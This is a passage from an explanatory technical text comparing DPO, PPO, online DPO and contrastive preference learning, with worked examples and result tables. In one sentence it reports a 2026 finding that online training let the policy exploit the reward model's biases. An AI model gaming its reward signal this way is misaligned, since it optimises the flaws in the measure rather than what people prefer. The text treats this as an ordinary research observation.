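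Training is then ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen response is 80% at $\beta = 1$ but only 53% at $\beta = 0.1$. Predicting 80% at $\beta = 0.1$ would require the ratio between the two probabilities to change by a factor of about a million instead of four. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the policy to change a lot, as it does with PPO.

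Liu and colleagues describe DPO as maximum likelihood estimation in which the policy itself represents the differences in reward. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough network, DPO has the same optimum as fitting a reward model and maximizing the penalized reward. The reinforcement learning step for text was one way to compute this optimal policy, which already had a formula.

### Does DPO match PPO in practice?

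*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing methods, including PPO, with almost no tuning. It left open how the policy behaves on responses unlike those in the data.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that this is DPO's weakness. In their example, the reference model writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third. People prefer the first response to the second, and no comparison includes the third. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities for the first two responses, so it is at its minimum whenever the policy sometimes writes the first and never writes the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO could not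 produce this policy, because the KL penalty for writing the third response would be infinite.

They conclude from this that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO can't find every policy that does. The second claim depends on the zero in the example. A language model gives every response some probability, however small, so any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the best policy for some reward function that fits the comparisons equally well. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods for text.

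PPO and DPO can arrive at different policies that fit the comparison data equally well. PPO samples responses outside that data and penalizes the policy for those it has made too likely. DPO never samples from the policy, so it doesn't correct such responses directly. Xu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that no comparison covered from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely and learned the best policy.

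They then compared the methods on language models, on tasks from dialogue to programming, and report that PPO beat DPO in every experiment. Good results with PPO depended on normalizing the advantages, using large batches and slowly updating the reference model. Their most striking result was on a set of competition programming problems, where their 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO had a success rate of 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter model. This shows that PPO can work very well, but it is little evidence about DPO because AlphaCode is a different system.

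The two papers' findings are compatible if DPO does well with little effort and PPO does better with a lot of effort. Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs did poorly against simpler methods, which also suggests that it is easy to produce a weak PPO baseline.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) looks for the source of the gap between RLHF and DPO by bounding how far each method can fall short of the best policy. RLHF's shortfall is at most the reward model's largest error in the difference between any two responses' rewards. DPO's bound has the same form, but uses the reward implied by the policy. The comparison therefore depends on whether a separate reward model or the policy's own probabilities can represent people's preferences more accurately. These are worst-case limits over all pairs of responses, so they don't show which method does better on a typical task.

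Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, notes that repeated rounds of DPO usually beat a single round on academic benchmarks. In controlled experiments, much of this advantage came from the separate preference model that the repeated version uses to label new responses. Zhang therefore trains such a model first and uses its predicted probabilities as labels for a single round of DPO. A label of "70% likely to be preferred" carries more information than a win or loss, so the training signal is less noisy.

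Online DPO goes further back towards reinforcement learning. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, at every step the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss is applied to the best and worst. This is close to critic-free methods such as RLOO, which also score a group of fresh samples.

| Method | Reward model | Fresh responses during training | Critic | Responses generated per answer in use |
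|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Best-of-$N$ | Yes | No policy training | No | $N$ |
| DPO | No | No | No | 1 |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |

Training on fresh samples from the policy doesn't always help. In *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models across languages, ordinary DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there. Online DPO, with 16 responses per prompt and the same reward model, stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases during online training, whereas ordinary DPO uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset. This is a single set-up, but PPO with a frozen reward model carries the same risk.

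As of 2026, neither DPO nor reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is better in general. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model helps when labels are scarce or when the assumptions about preferences may be wrong. DPO is most attractive when the policy network can capture the preferences by itself.

### Why the cancellation fails for clips

DPO drops $\beta \log Z(x)$ because both responses start from the same prompt. The 2017 clips almost never started from the same state, and they usually stopped in the middle of the action.

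Suppose the agent gets an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, which does the job of the KL penalty, and leave out chance and discounting. The best policy then satisfies

$$\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V^*$ is the value under the best policy, including the bonus. The right-hand side is the action's advantage. If we add this up over a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$, the values in between cancel, leaving

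$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \alpha \sum_t \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_0) - V^*(s_k).$$

For text, with the KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, $s_0$ is the prompt and $V^*(s_0)$ is the $\beta \log Z(x)$ that DPO drops. The final state ends the episode, so its value is zero. When people compare two clips of a game, the values of two starting states and two final states remain. Estimating these values requires predicting how each game would continue, which takes a critic and so brings back reinforcement learning.

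The values would cancel if people compared two complete games that began in the same state, but that would take far more of their time.

### Two models of what people judge

The derivation above assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which is what the 2017 formula says. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people usually judge how good the actions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip's actions reduce the expected return compared with the best possible play. Regret is the sum of the clip's advantages under the best policy with the sign reversed:

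$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

A hypothetical delivery robot earns one point per metre. Its world has two states, smooth floor and carpet, and its actions don't affect which one it is on. On smooth floor it covers 3 metres a step at full speed and 2 at half speed. On carpet it covers 1 metre a step at full speed and none at half speed.

| Clip of two steps | Reward collected | Best possible reward | Regret |
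|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth floor, half speed | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Carpet, full speed | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If people judge by total reward, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that they prefer the clip on smooth floor. If they judge by regret, it gives an 88% chance that they prefer the clip on carpet, where the robot did as well as it could.

Knox and colleagues cite their 2022 study, in which the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better and needed fewer labels. The 2017 experiments give mixed evidence. The distance rule for Hopper made reward the basis for judgment, but in Enduro contractors preferred a car that was catching up, which fits regret better because neither clip had earned any points. Whether people judge by reward or regret probably depends partly on what researchers ask them to do.

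If people judge by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged by total reward, the model learns the advantages and treats them as rewards. In the robot example, it would give half speed a reward of −1 on either surface and full speed a reward of 0. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the exact advantages still learns an optimal policy. The agent's task is also easier, because the immediate reward already includes the long-term consequences of each action. They suggest this as one reason the 2017 approach works so well despite its unrealistic model of people.

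An agent with these advantages does not need reinforcement learning, because it can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. In simulations on small grid worlds with labels generated from regret, this did better than running reinforcement learning on the learned advantages. Reinforcement learning also brought back the constant-reward problem, in which an arbitrary zero point leads the agent to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

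Interpreting labels as regret also better justifies training chat models on single replies. If labellers can foresee where a reply will lead and judge it accordingly, their labels already reflect the later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. If the labels measure only the immediate reward, ignoring later turns is hard to defend.

### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret model to remove reinforcement learning from control. The advantage of an action equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, so they put this expression into the preference formula in place of the advantage. If $\sigma^+$ is the preferred clip and $\sigma^-$ the other, the loss is

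$$-\log \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \exp \sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The values of the first and last states no longer appear, because regret already accounts for them. In the robot example, with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, a policy that chooses full speed 73% of the time on either surface predicts the 88% preference for the clip on carpet. Training needs no reward model, critic or simulator. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each clip has one step and both clips start from the same state.

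They tested the method on six tasks for a simulated robot arm from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, they trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes, and cut clips of 64 steps from them. A program labelled the clips by regret, using an expert agent trained to succeed every time. The table gives success rates in percent for policies that received the robot's state as input and were trained on 2,500 clips with a label for every possible pair. P-IQL fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then applies reinforcement learning to the recorded data.

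| Task | Contrastive preference learning | P-IQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 80.0 | 70.6 | 83.7 |
| Button press | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.7 |
| Door open | 80.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| Drawer open | 83.6 | 71.1 | 66.7 |
| Plate slide | 61.1 | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| Sweep into | 70.4 | 60.6 | 55.3 |

PPO had 3.84 million extra steps of practice in the simulator, about 25 times as much data. With 20,000 clips and only one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning beat P-IQL on five tasks and PPO on four. When the policies worked from camera images, its lead over P-IQL shrank, and with the sparser labels the two were about equal. Contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

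These labels came from the regret model, so the experiments show that the method works if its assumption about people is true, but they are not evidence for that assumption. Hejna and colleagues note that P-IQL should also benefit from regret labels, since the reward it learns from them is well shaped, but the results might have been different if the labels had followed total reward.

Like DPO, the method has many solutions that fit equally well. If people are evenly split between two actions and no comparison covers a third, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. To choose among these solutions, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and one policy gives the preferred and rejected clips log-probabilities of −1 and −2, while another gives them −5 and −6. The original loss is 0.31 for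 both. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.69 for the first and 2.13 for the second, so training favours the first, which stays closer to the recorded behaviour.

Replacing reinforcement learning in control therefore requires assumptions that are not needed for text. People must judge by regret, so they must know roughly what the best play would be. The trainer must know how much people discount later events, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard for people to communicate. The proof that the method finds the best policy also assumes unlimited comparisons, and in practice the recorded clips must contain good behaviour. The MetaWorld policies started from recordings of agents that already succeeded about half the time. A new Pong agent has no such recordings, and Hejna and colleagues leave collecting feedback as the policy improves to future work.
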